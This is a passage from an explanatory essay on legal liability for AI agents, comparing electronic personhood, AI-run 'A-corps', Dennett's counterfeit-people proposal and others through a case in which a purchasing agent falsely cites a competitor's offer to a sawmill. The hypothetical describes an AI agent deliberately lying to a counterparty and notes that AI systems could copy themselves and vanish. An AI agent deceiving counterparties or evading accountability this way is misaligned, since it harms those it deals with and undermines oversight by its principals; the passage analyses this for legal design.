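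The objection is strongest if the robot alone is liable. A company is a legal person too, but a manager who commits fraud for it can still be sued personally. The Parliament's options also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and insurers could pay victims without robots becoming legal persons. By October 2020 the Parliament had abandoned the idea of legal personhood for robots and stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

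### The case for AI-run corporations

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the best current case for some form of legal status. It proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name.

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable is necessary but not enough. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, it may be right to make Walmart pay, but a legal system that could punish only Walmart could not punish the person best placed to prevent the crime. Likewise, someone may choose and instruct an AI agent carefully and still be unable to check its every decision. Making that person pay may compensate the victim but will not prevent much harm. Arbel and colleagues therefore want a penalty that affects the agent's own pursuit of its goals.

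A court first has to decide which agent to penalise. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and the court always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never change what Betty does. Identifying the right agent is harder with AI systems, because one can copy itself, hire others and vanish. If seventeen copies of a model work on a deal with another company's model, it may not be obvious how many agents took part.

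The A-corp avoids the question by attaching liability to money. Each action an AI takes for the A-corp must carry a digital certificate, which others can check against a public register. The AI in charge can give its helpers limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Any action that carries the certificate counts as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp cannot plead that a helper exceeded its role. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI in charge to protect the A-corp's money because, whatever its goals are, it needs to pay for computing power. An A-corp that trusts the wrong helpers will run out of money and disappear.

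Arbel and colleagues anticipate the charge of anthropomorphism and answer it much as Dennett, whom they cite, would. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it behaves in ways that tend to bring that thing about. But they rely on the intentional stance more heavily than Gervais and Nay, under whose proposal the principal still pays even if they are wrong about an agent's purposes. Fines will not deter an AI if Arbel and colleagues are wrong about its purposes. A purchasing agent whose only aim is to get a low price today may be indifferent to a fine that arrives next year, and the threat of bankruptcy would then remove bad A-corps only after they had cheated somebody.

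Another objection is historical. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers. They have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have a human owner on the register, but the owner might know nothing about how it was run, in which case a judge would have to ask the AI why the A-corp had lied.

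### Dennett on counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) argued that companies that use AI to generate fake people should be liable for it, a proposal that does not depend on what the AI intends. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his view that fake people are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and that governments must outlaw both making them and passing them on. He thought they threatened democracy, which needs citizens who are not deceived about who is talking to them.

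Dennett modelled his proposal on a safeguard against counterfeit money. Many copiers detect a pattern on banknotes and will not copy them. He wanted AI companies to put a similar watermark in anything that imitates a person, so that phones and computers could warn their users. He also wanted strict liability. Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?* quotes him as saying he would find it reassuring if executives and their technicians risked life in prison, as well as billions in restitution. If he meant courts to imprison people without proof of intent, his proposal conflicts with the principle in Morissette's case.

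Daniel Dennett, who named the intentional stance, held people fully responsible if they build machines that others are inclined to treat as having intentions. This was consistent with his earlier work, because he had never said that a predictable system should be blamed for what it does.

### Who pays the sawmill?

The proposals lead to different results for the $40,000.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the sawmill must prove |
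|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The furniture maker, and perhaps the agent's developer | The statement was false and caused the loss, and the defendant did not take reasonable care. |
| Gervais and Nay | The furniture maker, perhaps with a share for the developer | The agent had authority to negotiate, its false statement was purposeful, and the sawmill reasonably relied on it. |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Nobody, since the test sets oversight and not damages | Nothing, though a high score would help to show that the furniture maker should have supervised the agent. |
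| Electronic person | The agent, from its own funds or insurance | The agent itself committed the wrong. |
| Arbel and colleagues | The A-corp, up to what it owns | The message carried the A-corp's certificate, and the false statement in it caused the loss. |
| Dennett | Whoever made or passed on a counterfeit person | The agent passed for a human and this caused the loss, with no need to prove carelessness or intent. |

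Dennett's rule would help the sawmill only if the agent had posed as a human buyer. If the agent had introduced itself as an AI, the rule would not cover its lie about the competitor. California's bar on blaming an AI's autonomy would apply whichever approach a court there took, but the sawmill would still lack proof of intent.

Ayres and Balkin's approach and Gervais and Nay's differ most when the furniture maker has been careful. Suppose it had tested the agent, told it not to lie and checked a sample of its messages. Under a standard of reasonable care, the sawmill would probably lose. But if a human employee had told the same lie against orders, the furniture maker would probably have to pay, however careful it had been. Using an AI would therefore have reduced its duty, which Ayres and Balkin say should not happen. They could avoid this by using their other strategy, which is to presume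 that the agent intended the foreseeable result of its message, but that is very close to functional intent.

Talk of intent also helps to separate a lie from a mistake. The agent might have found the $90 offer in an old email and misread the date. If its logs contain no such email, and show that it planned to mention a competitor because the sawmill had refused a discount, a court has good reason to treat the statement as deliberate. The furniture maker holds those logs, but deleting them would not protect it under Gervais and Nay's proposal, which would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controls a system and cannot reconstruct what it did.

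An A-corp would make the message easy to trace, but the sawmill might still not recover its loss. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owner would normally risk only what is invested in the A-corp. Courts could reach the owner's other assets if, for example, the owner had been personally careless or had drained the A-corp's funds to cheat its creditors. The sawmill could refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp. But if it dealt with one that held $5,000, and the owner had done nothing wrong, it could prove its whole claim and still be $35,000 short.
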